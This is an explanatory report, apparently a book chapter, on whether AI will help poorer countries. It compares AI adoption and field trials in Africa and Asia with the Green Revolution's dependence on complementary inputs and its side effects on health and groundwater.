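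Whether these other things are essential depends on the advice. A weather forecast might lead a farmer to sow later, or to spend less on a crop likely to fail. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more and let others save as much as $560 each. Those who spent more needed money or a loan to act on the forecast, but those who saved did not. The spray is more like fertiliser, but fertiliser usually added to a harvest the farmer would have had anyway, whereas advice to spray may add nothing if there is no spray.

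### How shortages combine

Someone who lacks one essential input gains nothing from having the others, so separate national averages can give too hopeful a picture. As an illustration, suppose that 80 percent of people have electricity, 70 percent a connection, 50 percent a suitable device and 60 percent a language that the model handles well. If the shortages are independent, so that lacking one input makes a person no more likely to lack another, the share with all four is:

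0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.168, or about 17 percent

If the shortages fully overlap, everyone who has a device also has the other three inputs, so the share of people with all four is 50 percent. The share could be below 17 percent if different people tended to lack different inputs, but this is unlikely because poverty and remoteness cause many of these shortages at once.

In this example, giving everyone electricity would raise the lower figure only from 17 to 21 percent and leave the higher one at 50. A service that did not need the scarce device would raise the two figures to 34 and 60 percent. Removing a requirement can therefore help more than supplying something most people already have.

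Sierra Leone's schools provide a real example. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how many had electricity and internet access in 2020. The calculation assumes that a school needs both electricity and internet access to run an AI system on its premises. The last row applies the same calculation to the World Bank's 2024 figures for rural schools across sub-Saharan Africa.

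| Schools | With electricity | With internet | Both, if independent | Both, if fully overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, secondary | 34% | 8% | 2.7% | 8% |
| Sierra Leone, primary | 6% | 1% | 0.06% | 1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, rural | 68% | 32% | 22% | 32% |

The true figures are probably close to the last column, because few schools would pay for internet access without power to use it. Individuals' access to the internet and to devices overlaps in the same way. In Kenya, about 48 percent of people are online and smartphone penetration is roughly 70 percent, according to Agbeyangi and Lukose. Multiplying the two gives 34 percent, but nearly everyone who is online already has access to a device, so the share with both must be much nearer 48 percent. Less closely related needs, such as having a connection and speaking a language the model supports, are more plausibly independent,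 though city dwellers are more likely to meet both.

Even with full overlap, at most 8 percent of Sierra Leone's secondary schools and 1 percent of its primary schools could have run such a system, but hundreds of teachers there were soon using AI.

### Teachers in Sierra Leone

They used theTeacher.AI, a chatbot on WhatsApp. It passes a teacher's question to an OpenAI model, with instructions to answer in simple English and to assume that the classroom has few resources. The school needs neither electricity nor internet access, as long as the teacher can charge a phone somewhere and get a signal.

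In 2020, 86 percent of the country's schools were within range of a mobile network, and 91 percent of teachers in a later survey used WhatsApp every day. Combining these figures in the same way gives 78 to 86 percent. This is too high for the country as a whole, because the survey covered teachers in one non-profit school network who were being given the chatbot, and the coverage figure includes places where the signal supports only calls and texts. But the maximum for systems that run on school premises is 8 percent, so using teachers' own phones still has a clear advantage.

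Björkegren and colleagues analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers and head teachers sent to the chatbot over 17 months. More than two-thirds asked for facts or explanations of concepts, which people elsewhere might look up on the web. The researchers therefore entered a random sample of the questions into the local version of Google, loaded the top five results as a phone would, and compared those pages with the chatbot's answers.

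The average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, about 3,100 times as much as the average AI answer, which used 0.8. Web pages carry images, advertisements and code, while the answers were short pieces of text. Only about 2 percent of the pages came from Sierra Leonean sites. At local prices, loading a thousand pages cost $2.41. A thousand AI answers, including the computing, cost $30.70 in early 2022, about thirteen times as much as the pages. That fell to $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024, about an eighth of the cost of the pages.

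Nearly all of the remaining 30 cents is for computing, because the data for a thousand answers cost less than a tenth of a cent. The project paid for the computing, and it limited the chatbot to questions about education partly to stay within its budget. About 90 percent of the group sent fewer than 21 questions a month, and a teacher who sent 21 would have cost the project less than a cent a month.

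The cheaper AI answers were also better. The researchers asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers without knowing whether each came from AI or a web page. The teachers found inaccurate information in 10 percent of the AI answers and 31 percent of the web results, and rated the AI answers more relevant and helpful. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the web, because someone searching can read several pages and discard the poor ones, although doing so would use several times as much data.

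This is good evidence that AI needs less of one complement, cheap data, than the web does, and it supports the idea that a poorer country could skip part of the web as it skipped landlines. But all the teachers in the study had phones and one to several hours of training, and they used the chatbot in English, which 95 percent of those surveyed spoke at home. The median teacher sent only about three questions a month, and the share active in a given month fell from 70 percent at first to about 25 percent by the seventeenth month. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. The saving in data also depends on sending text rather than images. A farmer who sends a photograph of a leaf, as in Pethe's example, uses far more than 0.8 kilobytes.

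### What small AI can leave out

The World Bank uses the term *small AI* for tools designed to work where power, connectivity and devices are scarce. Some run a small model on the phone itself and need no connection. Nuru, for example, diagnoses crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Others connect basic phones to a large model. With Ask Viamo Anything, people dial a local number, ask a question aloud and hear the answer, so they need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. Conversations in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia usually lasted one round at first and about five once users had tried the service several times. The longer conversations suggest that people found the service worth using, but they don't prove that its advice was good.

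Plant breeders sometimes designed around a shortage too, as with BR11, the Bangladeshi rice for shallow-flooded land. Small AI can work without some of the things people normally need to get an answer, such as a connection, a smartphone or the ability to read. It can't supply the spray, medicine or specialist they may need to act on the answer, although it could suggest a cheaper remedy where there is one. It also doesn't reach everyone, since more than a third of adults in low-income countries have no phone of their own. The World Bank accepts that designing AI around what people already have limits how much it can do for them.

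### The IMF's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa

Schindler and colleagues estimate that, under current conditions, AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2 percent in total over ten years, compared with about 1 percent in Europe. GDP would rise by more, 0.4 percent, because higher productivity also attracts investment. With faster adoption and wider uses for AI, they estimate that productivity could rise by 2.1 percent and GDP by 4 percent, adding nearly half a percentage point to growth each year.

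They use a formula that economists have also applied to the United States and Europe:

Productivity gain = sum over all sectors of (sector's size relative to GDP × share of tasks AI can affect × share of firms or workers using it × saving on each task)

The formula multiplies these terms, so a sector where AI affects half as many tasks as in Europe, and a third as many firms use it, gets a sixth of the gain even if AI saves as much on each task. In sub-Saharan Africa, about four-fifths of jobs involve little that current AI can do, largely because so many people farm. Fewer than 10 percent of people there use AI, about a third to a half of the rate in Europe. The IMF also assumes that AI saves roughly a third as much on farm tasks as on tasks in other sectors.

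The investment effect comes from dividing the productivity gain by one minus capital's share of income. The IMF's results imply a share of about half, so the GDP gain is about twice the productivity gain. The more hopeful scenario adds up as follows, in percentage points over ten years:

| Source of the gain | Contribution |
|---|---|
| AI under current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI affects more kinds of work | 0.3 |
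| Adoption rises to around 40 percent | 0.8 |
| AI raises farm productivity | 0.8 |
| **Productivity gain** | **2.1** |
| Additional investment | 1.9 |
| **GDP gain** | **4.0** |

The share credited to each of the middle rows depends partly on the order in which the IMF adds them, because each increases the effect of the others. Herdt and Capule had the same problem when they estimated how much of Asia's extra rice came from seed, fertiliser and water.

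The IMF's formula does not include electricity, internet access or schooling. It discusses the lack of them at length as a reason why few people use AI, and assumes that reforms would bring them into use. The estimate shows what higher adoption could be worth, but not how much of the gain would come from each of the three. Focusing on adoption does seem right, because the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption.

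Nearly half of the 4 percent depends on investment rising in step with productivity, a bold assumption for a region where capital is scarce. Schindler and colleagues report that venture capital funding in Africa fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024, with 84 percent going to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They also estimate that effects the formula leaves out, such as price changes and workers moving between sectors, would subtract about 0.1 percentage points a year. They call this limited, but over a decade it comes to about 1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the gain in the hopeful scenario.

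In other respects the estimate may be too low. It assumes that AI saves about 30 percent on the tasks it affects, but some newer studies have found gains of almost 60 percent for programmers. It also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries that AI makes possible, whose effects could be large but are hard to predict from today's jobs.

The farming gain is plausible because the region's farms typically harvest only a quarter to a third of what their land could yield. But the IMF also cites trials in which digital advice raised yields by up to 15 percent, and by 20 to 30 percent when farmers also had complementary inputs. Part of the gain therefore depends on whether farmers can buy what the advice calls for. Without the assumed rise in farm productivity, the IMF's method would give a GDP gain of about 2.5 percent instead of 4.

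## Who in poorer countries uses AI, and who gains from it?

The IMF's optimistic estimate for sub-Saharan Africa depends on far more people there using AI. That increase is more plausible if use is low because AI has only recently arrived than if the gap with richer countries will persist.

### A short wait, then a wide gap

ChatGPT reached poorer countries within months, whereas steam engines, electricity and the internet took decades. More than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States when it launched in November 2022, but within six months half came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. About three-quarters of the world's people live in those countries, so they still produced only about a third as much traffic per person as the rest of the world.

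By April 2025 the gap between income groups was wide:

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

These are shares of people who were already online, so lack of internet access cannot explain the gap, though slow or expensive connections might. In a country where a quarter of people are online, 0.7 percent of internet users is less than 0.2 percent of the population.

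Economists have seen this combination before. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They separated how late each technology reached a country from its *intensity of use*, or how much people there ended up using it. In simplified form:

Use in a given year = ceiling × S(years since the technology arrived)

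S rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as a technology spreads. A late arrival shifts the curve to the right, and a low ceiling flattens it. Comin and Mestieri found that arrival dates in rich and poor countries had moved closer together, while the ceilings had moved further apart. In their model, these two changes account for about 80 percent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

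AI fits the first finding, since it reached most countries almost at once. It is too early to say whether it fits the second. A country that is three years behind and a country that will never use AI much can look the same in 2025, because both are still low on the adoption curve. Over time, the gap should shrink in proportion only for the country that is three years behind.

### Is the gap closing?

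Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. It bases the estimate on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the next edition (Microsoft, 2026) and, for the latest quarter, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

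| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI use between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between them has hardly changed, because use has grown by about 15 percent in the South and 17 percent in the North, so the South is not catching up by either measure. Similarly, equal percentage gains during the Green Revolution still left large and small farmers further apart in absolute terms.

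The term "Global South" also covers both middle-income countries and the very poorest. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts adoption below 10 percent in some of the least developed countries. It also finds lower use in countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

OpenAI's data give more reason for optimism. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. We would expect this pattern if poorer countries were starting late, but their growth began from a tiny base. If the usage rate grew by 10 percent in rich countries, from 25 to 27.5 percent, and by 40 percent in poor ones, from 0.7 to 0.98 percent, the rate in rich countries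 would fall from 36 times that in poor countries to 28 times, but the gap would still widen by more than two percentage points.

Anthropic measures how much people use its model Claude as well as whether they use it, which makes its figures closer to intensity of use. Its index is

Usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Anthropic publishes an index of Claude use by country, in which a value of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. In September 2025 the index was 2.9 for Canada and 0.36 for Indonesia. Anthropic also reports that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tends to have an index about 0.7 percent higher. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. The link looks much weaker among middle-income countries, so income is probably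 a poor guide to which of them will use AI most.

To test for catching up, Anthropic (2026) compared each American state's index in November 2025 with its value three months before:

ln(index now) = a + β × ln(index three months ago)

The gaps stay the same if β is 1, and close faster the further β falls below 1. For American states it was about 0.77, which would close nearly nine-tenths of a gap, measured in logarithms, in two years. If countries converged at that pace, Nigeria's index would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8 over the same period. Anthropic warns that a single three-month change is weak evidence even for the states. Between countries, it found no sign that low users were catching up or that high users were pulling away. Anthropic reported in a later edition that the 20 countries with the highest use had increased their share of all use per person from 45 to 48 percent.

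So far the evidence leans towards Comin and Mestieri's pattern, in which a technology reaches poorer countries early but lasting differences remain in how intensively countries use it. ChatGPT's growth in the poorest countries is the main evidence against this pattern, and a couple more years of data could change the conclusion. The new wheat seeds also spread quickly across India's irrigated districts, but use of the fertiliser that gave them most of their advantage took decades to reach high levels.

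People in poorer countries also use AI for different things than people in richer ones. Work is the most common use of Claude, but coursework makes up a larger share of use in the lowest-income countries, and personal use makes up a larger share in rich ones. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several reports that people in emerging economies more often use AI as a general problem-solver for informal work, small businesses, study and frontline services. It also cites a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which about 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Distrust is therefore unlikely to explain low use there.

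### Small firms are closer than individuals

Among established businesses the gap is much smaller. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. On average, about a fifth of small firms in the six developing countries had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The difference could be partly chance, because the US figure comes from at most 392 firms and so has a sampling error of at least four percentage points either way.

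In the developing countries, 87 percent of small firms already used text messages or messaging apps, although only 27 percent of their workers used a computer every day. Most of these firms would therefore need little new to use a chatbot that runs in a messaging app.

But the survey covers only formal firms with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction and services. It leaves out farms, and none of its six countries is in the low-income group. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. On this evidence, a Kenyan workshop with ten employees may use AI nearly as often as an American one, but the survey can't show whether the same is true of a market trader or a maize farmer.

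The World Bank finds wider gaps between countries, and between small and large firms, in more complex uses of AI than in simply having a chatbot. Firms with better management, a record of introducing new products or processes, better access to markets and more productive workers adopt AI more often and use it in more sophisticated ways. Firms that don't use AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs.

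Good firms may try new things sooner, as large farmers did with the new seeds, so none of this proves that AI makes good firms better. However, the World Bank cites research from China on the benefits of AI, which were largest for firms that were already highly productive and in regions with good digital infrastructure, finance and competitive markets.

### What the trials tested

Field trials can separate what AI does from the kind of person who chooses to use it. The main ones from poorer countries differ greatly in what people received along with the AI:

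| Place and purpose | Who took part | AI tool | What came with it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, business advice | 640 entrepreneurs | GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp | Little else | No average effect: stronger firms did about 15% better, weaker ones 8% worse |
| Ghana, mathematics | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools | Rori, a chat tutor | A phone and an hour of study time a week | Scores up 0.37 standard deviations |
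| Nigeria, English | Secondary pupils in Benin City | Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4 | Computers, internet, teachers and after-school sessions | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations |
| Kenya, primary care | 39,849 visits to 15 clinics | AI Consult, using GPT-4o | Digital records and coaching for trained clinicians | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Telangana, India, monsoon forecasts | Farmers in 250 villages | Statistical forecast | Nothing to help farmers act on it | Farmers adjusted planting and spending to the forecast |

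A standard deviation measures how spread out the pupils' scores are. A pupil in the middle of the class who gains 0.23 standard deviations overtakes about 9 in 100 classmates, and one who gains 0.37 overtakes about 14.

### Advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random group of Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and gave the others a standard business guide. The researchers tracked revenue and profits for five months. Owners with the adviser could ask it anything, but got no loan, stock or human mentor.

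If one business owner earned 200 dollars a month and another earned 100, the trial's results imply that the first would then earn 230 and the second 92, widening the ratio between them from 2 to 2.5. The poorer owner would lose income, whereas in the usual account of the Green Revolution small farmers gained later or gained less money, but mostly did gain. The trial's result is less certain than an average effect on all 640 firms would be, because it depends on splitting the sample by how well firms were doing beforehand.

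What might help the weaker owners depends on why they did worse. An early version of the study found that both groups used the adviser, but that weaker owners brought it much harder problems. The World Bank's account stresses that stronger owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and at carrying it out. If the problems were too hard for GPT-4, a better model might be enough. If the owners could not tell which advice was good for their own shop, a better model would help only by giving bad advice less often, and someone who knows the business, such as an experienced trader, might help more.

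The second explanation resembles what Foster and Rosenzweig found on Indian farms, where schooling paid more once the new seeds gave farmers unfamiliar decisions to make. Anthropic's data also partly support it. Claude's answers tend to match the education level of the user's message, and Anthropic concludes that countries with better-educated populations may benefit more from AI even at the same rate of use.

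### Tutoring in Ghana and Nigeria

Rori teaches mathematics through short chat lessons that work on cheap phones and weak networks. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) assigned some Ghanaian schools to use it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, while pupils in the other schools had only normal lessons. The World Bank puts the cost at about five dollars per pupil and the gain at nearly a full year of learning.

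There were only 11 schools, so one or two that were improving anyway could account for part of the difference. The pupils who used Rori also spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, and some of their gain may come from that hour and would have appeared if they had spent it on a workbook.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria that lasted only six weeks. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school stayed after lessons to practise English with Copilot in computer rooms. Teachers introduced each topic, gave pupils starting prompts and kept them on task. Pupils who attended more sessions gained more, but floods, teacher strikes and after-school jobs kept some pupils away.

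Pupils gained at every level of ability. Those who started with better marks gained more, so the programme probably widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. Girls started behind boys but gained more, so the programme narrowed the gap between them. Here too the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial measures the combined effect of AI, teachers and study time.

De Simone and colleagues equate the result to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling. Rori's effect was larger in standard deviations but was equated to only one year. The conversion depends on how much pupils normally learn in a year, so a moderate gain equals years of schooling where pupils normally learn very little. Standard deviations are a safer comparison, though the tests and subjects also differed.

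The Nigerian programme is AI's closest parallel to India's package districts, and it raises the same doubt about whether the package would work elsewhere. A school without electricity or a computer room could not run the same programme, whereas Rori needed only a phone for an hour a week.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake looks. The clinician makes the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits by clinicians who had the tool with visits by those who did not, using independent doctors to look for errors in the records.

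The researchers calculate that using the tool throughout Penda would avoid diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. But they found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Many primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit to a few could be hard to detect. OpenAI carried out the study with Penda, and the tool uses OpenAI's model, so independent confirmation would be very useful.

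Clinicians often left the software's red warnings unresolved in the early weeks, but did so much less after Penda had colleagues coach them and showed managers how each clinician was doing. The error reductions therefore came from the software and this support together, in clinics that already had trained staff, digital records and medicines. A rural health post without these has more mistakes to prevent but is less able to act on a warning.

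The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. One exception is a randomised trial of PROMPTS, a messaging service for mothers, in 40 Kenyan health facilities. Mothers who used it knew more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. PROMPTS combines software with staff who answer the questions it passes on, much as the Green Revolution combined new seeds with water, fertiliser and credit. In Bangladesh, using AI to read eye images let clinics screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. This screening helps patients only if they are then treated.

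### Forecasts in Telangana

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*) gave farmers in randomly chosen villages a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, more than a month ahead. Farmers who learned the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less. Those who got better news than expected spent more on their crops.

Acting on a forecast takes little judgement beyond deciding whether to trust it, whereas the Kenyan business owners had to weigh each piece of advice. The trial offered some other villages insurance against a late monsoon instead of the forecast. No village got both, so the trial can't show whether insurance would have made farmers bolder in acting on a favourable forecast.

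The World Bank counts the Telangana forecast as AI, but it predicted only one event. India's agriculture ministry has since sent monsoon forecasts from newer AI weather models to about 38 million farmers. That is more people than any chatbot trial has reached, though the figure doesn't measure whether the forecasts helped them.

### Do skilled and better-off people gain more?

The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps more skilled or less skilled people more. Stronger entrepreneurs gained in Kenya while weaker ones lost, and stronger pupils gained somewhat more in Nigeria. The best evidence that less skilled people gain more comes from call centres. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved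 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

Differences between the jobs explain much of the contrast. The call-centre agents answered one kind of question, and their company had already chosen the task, trained the assistant on past conversations and supplied the computers. The Kenyan owner had to decide what to ask, whether to believe the answer and how to pay for acting on it. AI can pass on what the best workers know when an organisation makes those decisions, but it tends to benefit people who already have good judgement when users have to make them alone.

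Small farmers faced an easier version of this problem, because they could watch a neighbour's field for a season before buying the same seed, and a good crop was easy to recognise. A shopkeeper can't see which of a competitor's decisions came from a chatbot, or which of them worked. Weaker users of AI are therefore less likely to catch up just by copying, as small farmers in Punjab did.

The trials reveal much less about money. None of the five in the table gave credit to some users and not others, so they cannot show whether richer users gain more because they can afford to act. AI makes advice cheaper, but older evidence suggests that money matters even when advice is free. Writing in Under Development, Mousa cites a review of randomised trials of free advice from human farm advisers. Farmers often learned new methods and even used them, but the effects on yields and profits were inconsistent,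 often because farmers lacked credit or buyers. She also cites an experiment that gave Indian textile firms free management consultants. Their productivity rose by 17 percent, though slowly, and most firms never took up practices that were freely available.

### Does supplying the missing inputs narrow the gap?

The trials with the most support, in English lessons in Nigeria and clinic visits at Penda, had good average results, while the one with the least, among shopkeepers in Kenya, did not. This fits the idea that AI needs a package of support. But the tasks were very different, and AI may just be better at helping with English lessons and clinic visits than with running a shop.

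A proper test would need four groups, as in the fertiliser trials: one given AI, one given the extra support, one given both and one given neither.

The Nigerian trial has only the "both" and "neither" groups, and the Kenyan business trial roughly compares "AI only" with "neither". Because no trial has all four groups, Nigeria's gain could come mostly from after-school teaching, from Copilot or from the combination. A ministry deciding whether to spend on teachers or software needs to know which.

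Even if a trial found strong complements, the package might not narrow gaps. It might raise everyone's results but help the best users most, as seems to have happened with strong and weak pupils in Nigeria. To narrow the gap, the support has to relieve a shortage that mostly affects people who are behind. The gains made by girls in Nigeria and novices in the Philippines show that this is possible. For the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs, the support might be an AI adviser that asks about the business first, suggests small and reversible changes, and passes hard problems to a person. Otis and colleagues did not test such a service.

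### Which results will last?

The Kenyan business trial and the Nigerian tutoring trial used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which is now several generations old. Penda used GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the call-centre assistant used a model older than either. Frontier models are now far more capable and can carry out long tasks instead of only giving advice. The effect sizes in these trials are therefore a poor guide to what the same services would achieve today.

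Results that depended on the model's limitations are the most likely to change. A current model would probably handle the weaker entrepreneurs' difficult questions better, and might keep an owner's accounts rather than explain how to keep them. That would reduce the skill a user needs. It could also help strong firms even more, because they have more work to hand over and can afford the most capable systems.

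Results that depended on people and places should hold for longer. Floods and strikes will still keep pupils away from a computer room, and clinicians can ignore a warning from a better model just as easily. The Telangana finding depends on how accurate the forecast is and how much farmers already know about the coming season, and is unrelated to chatbots.

### Workers who compete with AI

People can gain or lose from AI without using it, as farmers did from the new seeds without planting them. A freelance translator whose competitors use AI may lose income, much as rice growers whose land was unsuitable for the new seeds did when rice prices fell.

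So far, workers in poorer countries are less exposed to automation by AI. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It could assist with another 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group. Office workers early in their careers seem the most vulnerable. In India, monthly job postings fell in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI, and in China the fall was steepest for highly educated beginners.

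Work for foreign clients may be at greater risk. On one big online marketplace for freelancers, clients sent 39 percent fewer jobs to developing countries in 2025, according to the World Bank. The figure comes from a single company, and clients might have moved elsewhere. Other studies cited by the World Bank find no measurable effect, or suggest that outsourcing could grow as AI makes workers more productive. Total employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has so far risen in developing countries. An AI assistant that makes beginners much better at the job, as in the Philippine call centres, may win a company more clients or let it hire fewer beginners.

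AI also creates work in poorer countries, some of it badly paid. In 2023, some Kenyans who labelled data for training frontier models earned only $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the legal minimum wage was about $1.20. They received little of the revenue from the technology they helped build, somewhat like landless labourers in Punjab who brought in a larger harvest for the same daily wage.

The World Bank cites an optimistic scenario for the 2020s in which AI raises yearly growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. The developing countries' lead in growth therefore shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At those rates, their output relative to that of advanced economies would take about 56 years to double, instead of 25 without the AI boost. Mousa expects poorer countries to gain from AI but fall behind in relative terms. That is slightly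 too gloomy even on these numbers, because poorer countries would still be catching up, though much more slowly.

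## Does safety also depend on what surrounds the technology?

Some of the inputs that raised harvests during the Green Revolution also caused harm. Insecticide made people who sprayed it ill, fertiliser washed into rivers and wells, and pumps lowered the water table, leaving less water for later farmers. Governments often made these inputs cheap but did little to train farmers or regulate what they used.

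### Insecticide, run-off and free electricity

From 1973 to 1986, the Philippine government urged small rice farmers to use farm chemicals heavily, under a scheme called Masagana 99. Rice Today's *The power of policy* attributes the growth in spraying largely to a fear that pests would cancel out the gains from modern varieties. Pest-resistant varieties did little to slow that growth.

Pingali, Marquez and Palis (1994), in *Pesticides and Philippine Rice Farmer Health*, followed 152 rice-farming households over several seasons and gave them medical examinations. The insecticides they used were all in the World Health Organization's two most hazardous classes. Rich countries had banned or severely restricted most of the chemicals that the study links to illness. For each farmer, the researchers added up the cost of treatment and of lost working time. For a typical farmer who neither smoked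 nor drank, their results imply that

Health cost in pesos = 1,084 × (1 + insecticide doses per season)^0.486

Most farmers sprayed twice a season, which raised the health cost from 1,084 pesos to 1,849. The two doses added 492 pesos of profit but 765 pesos of health costs, so the farmer ended up 273 pesos worse off. That loss is uncertain, because the farmer would break even if the exponent were 0.34 instead of 0.486, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence that insecticide made farmers ill is stronger than the evidence that it left them worse off overall.

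Farmers also knew little about how to protect themselves. Many tied a cloth over the nose and mouth, but those who did had more illnesses, probably because the cloth soaked up the chemicals and they breathed through it. Farmers who already felt ill may also have been more likely to wear one. Philippine hospitals reported 4,031 acute pesticide poisonings between 1980 and 1987, 603 of them fatal, according to India Environment Portal's *Tarnished terrain*. The true number was probably higher, because most victims never reached a hospital.

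Spraying could even make pest outbreaks worse. On the Indonesian island of Java in the 1980s, insecticide killed the insects that ate the brown planthopper, a rice pest, and the planthoppers then multiplied unchecked, according to *The 2nd green revolution* in Rice Today.

Fertiliser carried by water harmed people who had never farmed. Indian farmers apply fertiliser early in the growing season, which falls in winter for wheat and mostly in summer for rice, so babies' exposure varied with the month and state in which they were conceived. Brainerd and Menon (2014) used this variation in *Seasonal effects of water quality* to estimate that a 10 percent rise in farm chemicals in the water around the time of conception raises infant mortality by 4.64 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 8 percent. Women also did more field work during the sowing months in years with more land under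 wheat, so the chemicals may not account for the whole effect.

The harm was greatest for the children of poor, uneducated women in the countryside. India's 1974 law against water pollution dealt mainly with factories and sewage, and the authorities enforced it weakly. Subsidies also encouraged farmers to use too much fertiliser.

In Punjab the problem was the price of electricity. Farmers had been paying a flat fee of 50 rupees a month for each unit of a pump's horsepower, so an extra hour of pumping already cost nothing. In February 1997 a new state government abolished the fee. Gupta (2021), in *Free Power, Irrigation and Groundwater Depletion*, explains that this removed the reason to keep a small pump. The fee had been about 3,000 rupees a year for an ordinary pump, which can lift water about 10 metres at most, and about 7,200 rupees for a submersible pump, which can draw from much deeper.

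Gupta compared Punjab with Haryana, a similar state next door that kept a flat fee. The average Punjab village started with 76 shallow wells and by 2000–01 had gained about 40 relative to Haryana. Gupta estimates that the water table fell by an extra 0.86 metres at a typical Punjab well. The comparison depends partly on whether the fall is measured in percentages or metres. In the village averages, the depth to water grew by 45 percent in Punjab and 29 percent in Haryana, but Haryana's water was deeper to begin with and sank further in metres.

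Free power increased irrigated land by 18 percent in two years, according to CGIAR's *When the remedy is worse than the disease*. But as the water table fell, ordinary pumps stopped working, and farmers had to buy submersible ones or go without. *Empowering Small Farmers Through Water Conservation* (2025) reports that deep tubewells rose from 0.2 percent of Punjab's wells in 1993–94 to 48.9 percent in 2017–18. By 2017 Punjab was using two-thirds more groundwater than flowed back in.

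### Fewer infants died where the new seeds spread

These harms came with a large benefit to health. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) studied about 600,000 births in 37 developing countries between 1961 and 2000. Its method is similar to that of Gollin and colleagues, but uses the crop mix of each small area instead of each country. Infant mortality in the sample fell from 18 percent in the early 1960s to 8 percent in the late 1990s. The paper estimates that the new varieties caused 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points of this fall, or about a quarter to a half of it. Poorer households benefited more.

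*The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020) followed Indian districts over time and reached a similar result. It found that babies born when more of their district's land was planted with high-yielding varieties were more likely to survive, even compared with their own siblings. Low-caste and rural children gained most. Bharadwaj and colleagues admit that they had no clean natural experiment, since a state that promoted the new seeds may also have built schools and roads in the same districts.

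They interpret their estimate as the net effect after subtracting the harm from fertiliser. That is probably right for pollution that stays in the district, but a river can carry fertiliser to another district, where their method would not link the harm to the seeds. Their data also end in 1998, partway through a period, 1992 to 2005, when Brainerd and Menon's figures show farm chemicals in the water becoming much more common. Neither study of infant deaths counts poisoned adults or lost groundwater.

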